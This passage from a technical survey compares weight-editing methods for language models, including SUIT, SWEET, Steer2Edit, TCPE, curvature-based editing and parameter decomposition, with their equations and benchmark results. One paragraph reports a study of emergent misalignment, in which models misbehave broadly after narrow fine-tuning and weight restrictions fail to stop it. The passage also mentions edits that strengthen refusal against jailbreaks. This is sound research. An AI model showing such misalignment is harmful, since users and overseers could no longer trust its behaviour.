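*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) derives its protected directions from the weights instead of activations. Its method, SPHERE, finds the directions along which the matrix's weight vectors vary most and removes the components along them from every edit, to keep the weight vectors as evenly spread over a sphere as they were before. SPHERE needs no sample of text, but the weights are only an indirect guide to which directions matter. If ordinary keys have large components in a direction where W's weights are small, an edit along that direction will still change the outputs for those keys. Like AlphaEdit,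 SPHERE passes the coordinate-change test for rotations of the hidden layer but not for general rescaling.

Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, restricts both the key and the value. For the key, they find the main directions that the keys of 10,000 subjects share, and remove enough of them to account for a chosen fraction of the keys' total squared length, such as 40%. The remainder should be more specific to the subject.

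For the value, SUIT looks for two directions in the residual stream, w₁ and w₂, and swaps the amounts of them in the current state h. This adds

δ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the swap is a reflection, so the new state has the same length as the old one. SUIT uses a penalty to encourage perpendicular directions but doesn't enforce them. Its limit on length resembles the one in NAS but applies to the whole state rather than a single layer's output.

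Park and colleagues used a stricter test than most. They kept only facts the model already knew, and the right answer had to be the model's top prediction. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, the scores were:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
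| Llama-3-8B | SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.3 | 95.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-J | SUIT | 98.6 | 93.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 97.1 | 91.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SUIT | 99.5 | 86.8 | 74.4 |

Most of the gain in specificity comes from restricting the keys. On Llama-3-8B, restricting only the key gave a specificity of 74.7, compared with 44.6 for restricting only the value.

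Park and colleagues also measured how much of an edit's effect on similar subjects came through the shared directions. In the first edited layer, the share was 68% for MEMIT, 81% for AlphaEdit and 2% for SUIT. SUIT is designed to keep this share low. AlphaEdit's figure is surprising because its projection should block the directions that ordinary keys use most. Evidently, its cut-off can still let through directions that many subjects share.

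### Damage to structured knowledge

Some overlap between facts is useful to a model. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) arranged 2,048 entities in three different circular orders and trained a small transformer on invented facts about which entity lies one to four places away from another. The model answered correctly even for relations it had seen only in combination with others, and its hidden states for the entities formed a ring.

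They then used ROME to replace one correct answer with an entity one to four places away from it. The edit should have preserved facts about a second circular order, but accuracy on those facts fell by 2 points when the new answer was one place away, 67 at two places and 75 at three or four. Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average.

Nishi and colleagues measured the distortion by calculating how much the distances between all pairs of hidden states had changed. This measure correlated closely with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905), and larger jumps caused more distortion. They call the effect representation shattering. The experiment doesn't establish that the broken ring causes the errors. A larger jump probably also needs a larger correction, which does more damage under the interference formula whether or not the entities form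 a ring.

The effect was milder in Llama-3-8B. The experiment used MEMIT to make 36 edits about the calendar, such as making August, instead of September, come eight months after January. As the errors grew from one month to three, the ring formed by the months became more distorted, and scores on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

Making all keys perpendicular would stop edits from interfering with each other. But these results suggest that similar representations for neighbouring months may help a model work out facts it has never read, and perpendicular keys would remove that similarity.

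### How many edits a model can take

The answer depends heavily on the test. The longest series on CounterFact comes from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who made all 20,877 edits one at a time and used the lenient criterion:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Specificity | Specificity before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 89.8 |
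| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit with NAS | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 83.7 |

With NAS, Llama-3-8B and GPT-J retain nearly all the edits, but their specificity is about 60, only about 10 points above the 50 expected from a model whose predictions don't depend on the subject. Results look much better on zsRE, which tests less closely related facts. After about 19,000 edits using AlphaEdit with NAS, the three models gave the new answer as their top prediction 92% to 97% of the time, and specificity changed by no more than about 5 points in any of them.

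Even 1,000 edits change a model in ways that standard tests miss. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt and gave the same noisy prompt to the model before and after editing. With AlphaEdit, the average cosine similarity between the two final hidden states was 0.68 in GPT-2 XL, 0.83 in Llama-3-8B and 0.87 in GPT-J. It is unclear how much this drift matters, because noisy embeddings don't correspond to real text. But ordinary prompts on related topics gave similar figures, between 0.74 and 0.83. Adding a penalty for changed predictions on noisy prompts raised the scores by at most two points.

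For Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit alone sustains roughly 2,000 to 4,000 edits by the lenient test, and NAS extends this to more than 20,000 if low specificity is acceptable. An editor who needs the model's top answers about similar subjects to stay the same can make far fewer edits. SUIT still changed about a quarter of those answers after 1,000 edits.

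## Edits along learned directions

AlphaEdit and SUIT use directions estimated from activations to protect what should stay the same. An editor can also use such directions to find what should change. This involves finding a basis in which the behaviour being edited takes up few directions, then editing the weights in that basis. The basis may come from contrasting examples, a network trained to describe activations sparsely, or the curvature of the model's loss, and the meaning of "local" depends on which source is used.

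### Projecting a direction out of the weights

Suppose that a unit vector d in the residual stream tracks a behaviour, such as the difference between average activations on requests a model refuses and requests it answers. If the matrix W writes to the stream, the editor replaces it with

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W = W − d(Wᵀd)ᵀ

This is the rank-one edit that removed f in the earlier two-dimensional example. It writes only along d, and its trigger is Wᵀd, so it acts on exactly the inputs for which W already writes along d.

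The edit is therefore local in the sense that it removes only d from W's output, but it does so on every prompt, including prompts where some other behaviour needs d. ROME, by contrast, is designed to leave W's output unchanged on most inputs. Editing only certain neurons or attention heads limits the damage, but the unedited ones can still write along d.

### SWEET: removing the effect of distractions

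*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied projections to five reasoning models, editing each in five steps. Adding irrelevant information to maths problems lowered the models' average accuracy from 65.2% to 53.7%, although the right answers had not changed.

1. **Collect pairs.** Find up to 20 problems that the model solves as written but gets wrong with the irrelevant information.
2. **Find a token-level direction.** Give the model the same reasoning text after each version of the problem, pick the positions where its predictions differ most, and average the differences in activations there.
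3. **Find a sequence-level direction.** Let the model write its own answer to each version, and compare the average activations over the two complete answers.
4. **Score the components.** A neuron's score is the average of a_j(d·w_j), the amount it adds along d. Attention heads get the same kind of score.
5. **Project.** Remove the token-level direction from the top 25% of neurons with positive scores, and the sequence-level direction from all heads with positive scores.

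If half the neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model score positively, the edit alters about 57,000 output columns. But within each layer, all these changes are along the same direction d, so together they form a rank-one edit.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems for two of the models. Steer2Edit is another weight-editing method that uses contrasting examples.

| Method | Qwen 32B, distracted | Qwen 32B, original | Llama 8B, distracted | Llama 8B, original |
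|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.4 | 75.4 | 46.1 | 60.0 |
| Steering activations | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52.7 | 63.2 |
| Steer2Edit | 71.0 | 76.9 | 56.4 | 65.4 |
| SWEET | 75.7 | 78.1 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

Across all five models, SWEET raised accuracy to 65.5% on the distracting problems and 67.2% on the original ones. Much of the gain on the distracting problems doesn't seem to require a direction for irrelevant information. Budget forcing, which cuts a model's reasoning short, achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 62.4%.

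A separate test provides evidence that the token-level direction is specific to distractions. Removing only that direction reduced the share of answers that repeated wording from the irrelevant information by 77.5%, while removing only the sequence-level direction reduced it by 0.6%. The token-level edit also made reasoning much more efficient on distracting problems but not on the original ones. All these tests used mathematics and one kind of distraction, so they provide little evidence about the edit's side effects elsewhere.

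SWEET's directions depend mostly on the contrast data, but partly on the model's stored axes. Before normalising the average difference, Fu and colleagues divide each coordinate by a measure of how much it varies between pairs. Suppose the average difference is (1, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Ignoring a small stabilising term, the method would choose a direction proportional to (3, 1). In a copy of the model rotated by 45 degrees, the average difference lies along one axis, so the division doesn't change its direction. The method would then choose the equivalent of (1, 1), about 27 degrees from its choice in the original model. SWEET therefore fails the coordinate-change test for rotations of the stream. Using the full covariance matrix would avoid this, but 20 pairs are far too few to estimate one in thousands of dimensions.

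### Steer2Edit: adding as well as removing

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a plain difference of averages, v, between the block outputs on answers that show a behaviour and on answers that don't. They then change each attention head or neuron by

D = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ and k̂ are unit vectors. The edit has to write along v̂ if it is to leave perpendicular directions alone. For the trigger, Sun and colleagues want the change along v to rise and fall with what the component already writes along v. Choosing k̂ proportional to Wᵀv makes the two perfectly correlated, because (Wᵀv)·x = v·Wx.

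The size λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Components with |g| below the threshold ρα stay unchanged. Lowering ρ strengthens the whole edit, and raising α concentrates it on fewer components. Projection uses the same two directions with λ = −|Wᵀv̂|, which removes exactly what the component writes along v.

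For a single neuron with a positive average activation, the Steer2Edit formula reduces to adding |λ|v̂ to the neuron's output column, regardless of the column's length. Like any edit that adds a fixed vector to a column, it fails the coordinate-change test for rescaling. A projection passes that test because it changes each column in proportion to its length. Steer2Edit does better than SWEET under rotations, because a plain difference of averages rotates with the model.

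Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on three goals: refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks, preferring true answers, and reasoning more briefly. At matched performance on unrelated tasks, it beat the best activation-steering method by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% respectively. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because they searched over three settings and mostly reported the best configurations. On Mistral-7B, one simple steering method refused harmful requests about as well as Steer2Edit.

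The best edits for refusal and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that different kinds of component encode these behaviours. But success at a few heads doesn't rule out equally good edits elsewhere, a weakness Wang and Veitch identified in this kind of inference. Sun and colleagues also tuned the editing budgets for heads and neurons separately, which affects how sparse each part of the edit looks.

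### From activations to weights

Keeping a direction out of a model's activations can prevent a behaviour even if blocking weight changes along that direction does not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. When the experimenters kept a small set of directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers, but it also largely failed to learn the narrow task. When they instead stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along those directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

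A likely reason is that these matrices already wrote along those directions before fine-tuning. New inputs could make them write more, even if their weights along those directions never changed. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments trained different sets of matrices.

SWEET's projection avoids this problem because it removes what a component already writes. But removing the directions from a model's activations after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. A direction can be necessary for learning a behaviour without accounting for all of it afterwards.

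### Editing inside a transcoder

Contrasting examples give one direction for one behaviour, whereas a transcoder gives thousands of directions at once, because it learns to reproduce an MLP block's output as a sparse sum of features. *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Xue, Bolik and colleagues, 2026) introduces TCPE, a method that replaces one MLP block with a transcoder and then applies ROME's formula to the transcoder's output matrix. The key k is now a list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. TCPE keeps only the columns of D that belong to features whose activation in k is above a chosen threshold.

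Discarding the columns of inactive features doesn't change the output for k, because k is zero there, but it does change how the edit affects other inputs. The edit has no effect on a prompt that activates none of the edited features. In TCPE, "local" therefore means affecting only inputs that share active features with the edited input, and the transcoder's sparsity objective largely determines which inputs those are.

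Xue and colleagues tested TCPE by having CodeLlama-7B translate 600 Java functions into D, a less common programming language. They ran ten tests on each translation, grouped the failures by error message, and made corrections for four common types of error. The table compares TCPE with other methods, including LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a low-rank change to its weights.

| Method | Targeted errors fixed (%) | Correct translations broken (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
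|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.5 |
| Transcoder swapped in, no edit | – | – | 58.3 |
| TCPE | 32.9 | 6.9 | 64.0 |
| ROME | 29.8 | 16.2 | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 7.1 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| LoRA | 29.1 | 10.4 | 60.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 12.1 | 2.6 | 61.3 |

TCPE fixed only slightly more of the targeted errors than ROME, but it broke fewer than half as many correct translations. A transcoder with no more features than the original block has neurons reached 63.0%, close to the 64.0% of the main result, so a large dictionary doesn't seem essential. The 64.0% is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from eight activation thresholds, which gave between 61.5% and 64.0% on the same functions.

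In another experiment, Xue and colleagues updated only the 16,237 inactive features, and the edits fixed almost nothing. Changing the column of a feature whose activation is zero can't affect the output, so the edits were bound to fail whatever the features represent. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the few highly active features carry most of the relevant information.

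When editing facts, TCPE was more specific than ROME but generalised less well. On CounterFact with Llama-2-7B, TCPE scored 62.5 for specificity to ROME's 46.9, but 49.1 on paraphrases to ROME's 59.7. A rewording that activates different features receives less of the edit. ALOE's gates often failed on rewordings in a similar way.

### Errors in the dictionary

A transcoder is a second model that copies the first imperfectly, and with TCPE its errors become part of the edited model. In CodeLlama, swapping in transcoders of three sizes at three layers gave accuracies between 56.1% and 58.3%, so the errors did little damage to overall accuracy on this task. Results on individual functions could still have changed, even though the averages were similar.

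Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, keep these errors out of the model by leaving its original MLP blocks in place. They run a transcoder alongside each block and add only the difference that the edit makes:

Σ_u z_u (f̂_u − f_u)

Here z_u is the activation of feature u, and f_u and f̂_u are its output vectors before and after the edit. The transcoder's reconstruction error cancels out. The system applies a stored edit only if the features that matter most for the new prompt overlap enough with those recorded for the edit.

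SCAN maintained performance on tests of academic knowledge and school arithmetic after 3,000 successive edits, while the scores of other methods gradually fell. But SCAN is an external-memory editor, so the model answers as it originally did unless a prompt triggers a stored edit.

If transcoder features were close to combinations of a few neurons, an editor could translate feature edits back into the original weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski hypothesise that transcoder directions are sparse combinations of neuron directions plus noise. They trained transcoders with a penalty that favours such combinations. In many cases the combined neurons had related meanings, but their automated evaluations didn't detect this. It is still unclear whether translating an edit this way would preserve its effect.

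### How training changes which features look editable

Editors who use a dictionary often choose which features to change by ranking them by how much damage removing each one causes. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this ranking can fail badly. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, a few enormous activations make one direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce that direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

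For example, a dictionary can represent the activation (10, 0) with a single feature along the first axis, or with the two directions from earlier, f = (1, 1)/√2 and g = (1, −1)/√2, at a strength of 7.07 each, so that their second coordinates cancel. Removing f from the second representation halves the first coordinate and makes the second nonzero, leaving (5, −5). Both f and g therefore seem important, although neither has a meaning of its own here.

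In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in a dictionary trained from a different random start. To check that broken cancellation was the cause, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that is perpendicular to the dominant direction. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The problem was not visible in overall reconstruction scores. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

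They tried two remedies. One removes the dominant direction from the activations before training the dictionary and adds it back afterwards. The other keeps the existing dictionary but leaves features aligned with that direction out of the ranking. They then chose five of the top 50 features under each approach and changed their activations to make the model switch between "is" and "are". An edit succeeded only if the model switched when the subject changed and did not switch when only another noun changed:

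| Model | Standard dictionary and ranking | Same dictionary, corrected ranking | Retrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

The corrected ranking uses the same dictionary as the standard one, so the standard edits failed at least partly because they used the wrong features. But success rates in GPT-2 and Qwen remained low with both remedies. These experiments also changed activations rather than weights.

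Transcoders copy an MLP block's output instead of the whole stream, so this fault may affect them less. More broadly, a sparsity objective doesn't fully determine the basis. Even after the retraining, only 44% to 68% of all features had a close match in a dictionary trained from a different random start, so an edit to one feature may have no counterpart in another equally good dictionary.

### The curvature basis

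*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) derives a basis for each weight matrix W from the curvature of the loss. The curvature along a weight change D measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in that direction. If a is the input to W and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output, the curvature along D is approximately the average of (g·Da)². For a rank-one change D = uvᵀ, this becomes the average of (g·u)²(v·a)².

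Merullo and colleagues use a method called K-FAC, which approximates the average of this product by the product of the two averages:

E[(g·u)²(v·a)²] ≈ (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv), where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

The curvature is approximately the Kronecker product G ⊗ A, the matrix of all products of an entry of G with an entry of A. The full curvature of a single weight matrix would need a table with one row and one column for every weight. A plays the same role as C in ROME. If G were the identity, the formula would give ROME's measure of disturbance, so the curvature basis in effect weights each output direction by how much the loss depends on it.

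The eigenvectors uᵢ of G and vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues λᵢ and μⱼ, divide W into rank-one components:

W = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢ·Wvⱼ

The curvature along each component is about λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues rank the components by this value, keep the top ones that together make up a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, they kept 60% of the total curvature in the two MLP input matrices of layers 23 to 25, using statistics from about 20 million tokens.

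Removing low-curvature directions from the weights should remove memorised text. A memorised passage may depend sharply on a few directions, but other passages depend on different ones, so each of these directions has low curvature when averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts share keep high curvature.

The edited model almost stopped reciting passages from its training data, while its logical reasoning was nearly unaffected:

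| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly until the final sum, where it wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised such sums or calculated them with directions that few other tasks use.

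The edit is local as measured by average loss on the sampled text, so it does little to protect anything rare in that text. Accuracy fell most on the least common kinds of facts. On questions about companies' chief executives, it fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while on questions about countries' largest cities it barely changed. An editor could use this method to reduce recitation in general, but not to remove one passage and keep an equally rare fact.

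It is also unclear how much the curvature basis itself contributes. Merullo and colleagues compared it with singular value decomposition (SVD), which divides a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to them, and needs no data. They also tested BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to remove from examples of memorised text. These are the results for the 7B model:

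| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Famous quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature basis | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Both the curvature basis and SVD generalised much better to the quotations than removing individual weights did, which is good evidence for editing along directions. There was little difference between the two in this model, but the curvature basis had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, where 27.7% of quotations survived editing with the curvature basis and 39.6% survived editing with SVD.

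The curvature basis passes the coordinate-change test for rotations of the residual stream, because the eigenvectors of A rotate with it. It fails the test when the linear branch of a gated MLP is rescaled. The curvature along any weight change stays the same, but the eigenvectors of G change, because rescaling alters which directions are perpendicular. The deletion rule can then remove different parts from the original model and the equivalent rescaled one.

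Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, but the mechanisms inside a weight matrix might not be. Methods that split the weights into learned pieces don't require the pieces to be perpendicular.

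## Splitting the weights into parts that can be edited separately

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W of a trained model as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Piece c reads its input along V_c and writes along U_c, and Δ is the remainder. The same weights can be split this way into infinitely many different sets of pieces. Parameter decomposition chooses one set by training the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. If that succeeds, the basis for an edit comes from the weights themselves. Deleting or rewriting one piece should then leave the model's outputs unchanged on inputs where the model doesn't need that piece.

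### More pieces than dimensions

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into at most as many perpendicular pieces as its rank. Under superposition, the matrix represents more features than that, so each feature can't have its own piece. In the toy model that arranges five features like the corners of a pentagon, the matrix that compresses the features has rank two, so the decomposition yields two pieces. Each piece mixes at least four of the five features, and deleting it would damage all the features it mixes.

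With five pieces, the same matrix is

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + … + w₅e₅ᵀ

where e_i picks feature i out of the input and w_i is that feature's corner of the pentagon. Deleting w₃e₃ᵀ removes feature 3 and leaves the vectors for the other four as they were. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed a toy model that also passes five features through two dimensions. They got one piece per feature in the matrix that compresses the features, and again in the matrix that expands them. The model also had an identity matrix in the middle, which came out as two pieces that were active all the time.

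### From APD to VPD

The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025), learned components that could each span all of the model's weights, so storing one component took as much memory as storing the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, also 2025) replaced these components with rank-one pieces, each inside a single weight matrix, and tested which pieces are needed for a given input by weakening random ones. Both methods were developed mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and used it to decompose a small language model.

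In SPD and VPD, a second network predicts the importance g of every piece at every token. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that one can remove any part of it without changing the output. Training checks these predictions by multiplying each piece by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ

The importance of Δ is always 0, so the model has to work with or without it. VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

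| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under masks that an optimiser picks to do the most damage |
| Importance | The importance of all pieces, added up at each token |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens |
| Leftover | The squared size of Δ |

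SPD lacked the adversarial and frequency terms. The frequency term is there because a rank-one piece can still serve two purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of pieces that served one purpose when the input pointed along V and an unrelated one when it pointed the other way. The importance term doesn't favor splitting such a piece, since one piece needed on eight tokens adds the same penalty as two pieces needed on four tokens each. The frequency term adds a penalty of roughly n log₂(1 + n) for a piece needed on n tokens. This is 25.4 for the single piece and 18.6 in total for the pair, so the frequency term favors splitting.

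The adversarial term matters most to an editor. Suppose two pieces write opposite vectors on some input. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one changes the answer, so both should count as important. Random masks rarely produce the worst combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could find masks on supposedly unimportant pieces that made the model's predictions worse than random predictions. Deleting a piece from the weights means setting its mask to zero on every input, so the adversarial term in effect trains the pieces for specificity.

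It also rules out a decomposition that reproduces every output by giving each training text its own piece, like a lookup table. Those pieces would interfere as soon as the adversary switched the unneeded ones back on.

An adversary that could choose new masks for every input would reject good decompositions too. In a network with superposition, each unused piece adds a little noise, and most of it cancels. The adversary could delete exactly the pieces whose noise was negative, so the remaining noise would no longer cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary reuse masks across many inputs, which is also closer to what a weight edit does.

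### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and training used 9,972. Processing a token requires an average of 205 of these pieces.

The original model's loss is 2.71. With all the pieces and no Δ it is 2.72, so the pieces add up to nearly the whole model. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance at each token raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The results are worse when masks are chosen adversarially. Searching for harmful masks shifted the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces can still severely damage the model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue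 that an editor only needs robustness to the deletions one might realistically make, though they don't know how much robustness that is.

In the paper's online edition, Bushnaq and colleagues trace individual predictions through the pieces. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Deleting one piece from the last layer's attention output matrix makes "his" the top prediction. Six pieces on their own raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when an adversary controls the remaining pieces. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces to predict this one pronoun, so, as with neurons, producing an answer takes far more parts than changing it.

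### Rewriting the emoticon piece

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. Their goal was to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that "o" follows the opening colon or semicolon. Changing how the model treats colons in general would not do, because most colons don't begin an emoticon. In the MLP output matrix of the third layer, they found six pieces that fire on the first character of an emoticon and rarely elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one of the six and pointed its output vector at "o":

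W′ = W + (−αû − U)Vᵀ

Here û is the unit vector that raises the score of "o" in the model's output matrix, and α sets the strength. The minus sign is presumably there because the piece's activation is negative on emoticons. The activation's sign is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both U and V leaves the piece unchanged. The paper's captions describe adding the new vector to U instead of replacing U. Either way, the edit is rank-one and its trigger is V, which comes from the decomposition, whereas ROME has to compute its trigger from the keys of one chosen subject.

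They measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, first over the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the piece is important, and then over tokens across the dataset where it is not. For comparison, they trained LoRA on the same matrix, rewarding it for predicting "o" and penalising it for changing predictions on the neighbouring tokens.

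LoRA trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on neighbouring tokens, but larger ones across the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on both. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked an easy case, because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons. They also say that the manual edit was the first editing technique they tried, and that a vector chosen to avoid disturbing the last layer might do better.

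Both methods are hard to judge because the comparison uses the decomposition's importance scores to determine which tokens count as emoticons, both in LoRA's training examples and in the measures of side effects. If the piece is also important on an ordinary colon, writing "o" there counts as a success.

### Decomposing only what the edit needs

Decomposing a whole model to change one behavior is wasteful. But if the pieces are trained only on the text where the edit should apply, they reproduce the model's behavior on that text and behave unpredictably elsewhere. This happens because activations on a few prompts cover only a few directions, and training does not constrain what the pieces do in the others.

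Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on two streams of text at once. On the target text, an adversary can remove Δ, so the pieces must do the computation without it. On general text, Δ stays on and absorbs everything the target text doesn't use. Training penalizes pieces for being important on either stream, which discourages interference with general text.

The experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings and two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 pieces, some used by both prompts and some by only one. Deleting the pieces specific to one prompt erased its completion while changing predictions on other text by a KL divergence below 0.01. The pieces from the naive shortcut all had large side effects when deleted.

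A harder test was to make the model answer "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas. Vigouroux and Sharkey took a numpy piece a and a pandas piece b from the same matrix and exchanged their output vectors:

U_aV_aᵀ + U_bV_bᵀ → s U_bV_aᵀ + t U_aV_bᵀ

The factors s and t correct for the different strengths at which the two pieces fire. After one such swap in an attention value matrix and another in an MLP output matrix in the same layer, the model exchanged the two completions, both in the bare prompts and in real code. On most other text, predictions shifted by less than 0.1. This is better evidence than the deletions, because the pieces were trained to be safe to delete but not to be rewired. The swap was tried on only these two pairs of pieces, and the successful edit used both, so the result didn't come from searching through many candidates.

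These are short memorised sequences, which Vigouroux and Sharkey call a relatively easy target. A broader test targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. Many of them are also active on other text, so deleting all 1,638 would affect more than CSS. Deleting individual pieces chosen as specific to CSS damaged predictions on CSS but not on other programming languages.

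The target text also affects what counts as one piece. In the four-layer model, the numpy and pandas prompts use 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition, but the targeted method explains them with 77. If two mechanisms always fire together in a fixed ratio on the target text, one piece can stand for both, and no edit to that piece can separate them.

Redundancy is a bigger danger when an edit is meant to remove something. If a model has two mechanisms that produce the same answer, a decomposition that uses as few pieces as possible may find one and leave the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that learned the same copying task in two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the pieces. They found no sign of this problem for numpy and pandas, but found preliminary evidence of it for CSS.

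### Scoring edits by deletion

The edits so far were hand-picked. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested deletions more systematically, on one weight matrix in each of three public models.

1. **Choose targets.** Train a sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and pick a set J of its features.
2. **Choose pieces.** For each target feature, estimate how strongly every piece affects it, and take the top k, with k between 1 and 50.
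3. **Delete them** from the weights, so that W′ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ.
4. **Compare the changes.** Run the model on a million tokens and record the change Δf in each feature's activation.

The score is the targets' share of the total change:

localisation = Σ_{j in J} E|Δf_j| / (Σ_{j in J} E|Δf_j| + Σ_{i not in J} E|Δf_i|)

The averages cover the tokens on which at least one target feature is active. Cao and colleagues then divide this score by the score for deleting the same number of randomly chosen pieces, so a ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

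They compared VPD with three other methods. Their own, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse code for the residual stream and uses each feature in the code to switch one piece on or off. "PD Transcoder" is a transcoder whose read and write vectors they treat as pieces of the matrix. "VPD + internal" trains VPD's pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output as well as the model's final predictions. Each cell gives the ratio for one target feature, then for sets of up to 50:

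| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1, 2.8 | 2.7, 1.8 | 6.7, 11.1 |
| PD Transcoder | 3.0, 2.4 | 4.3, 4.0 | 2.5, 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| VPD + internal | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.5 | 1.1, 0.9 |

In every column, deleting the VPD pieces that seemed most responsible for a feature was less selective than deleting random ones, and the difference was clear in Gemma.

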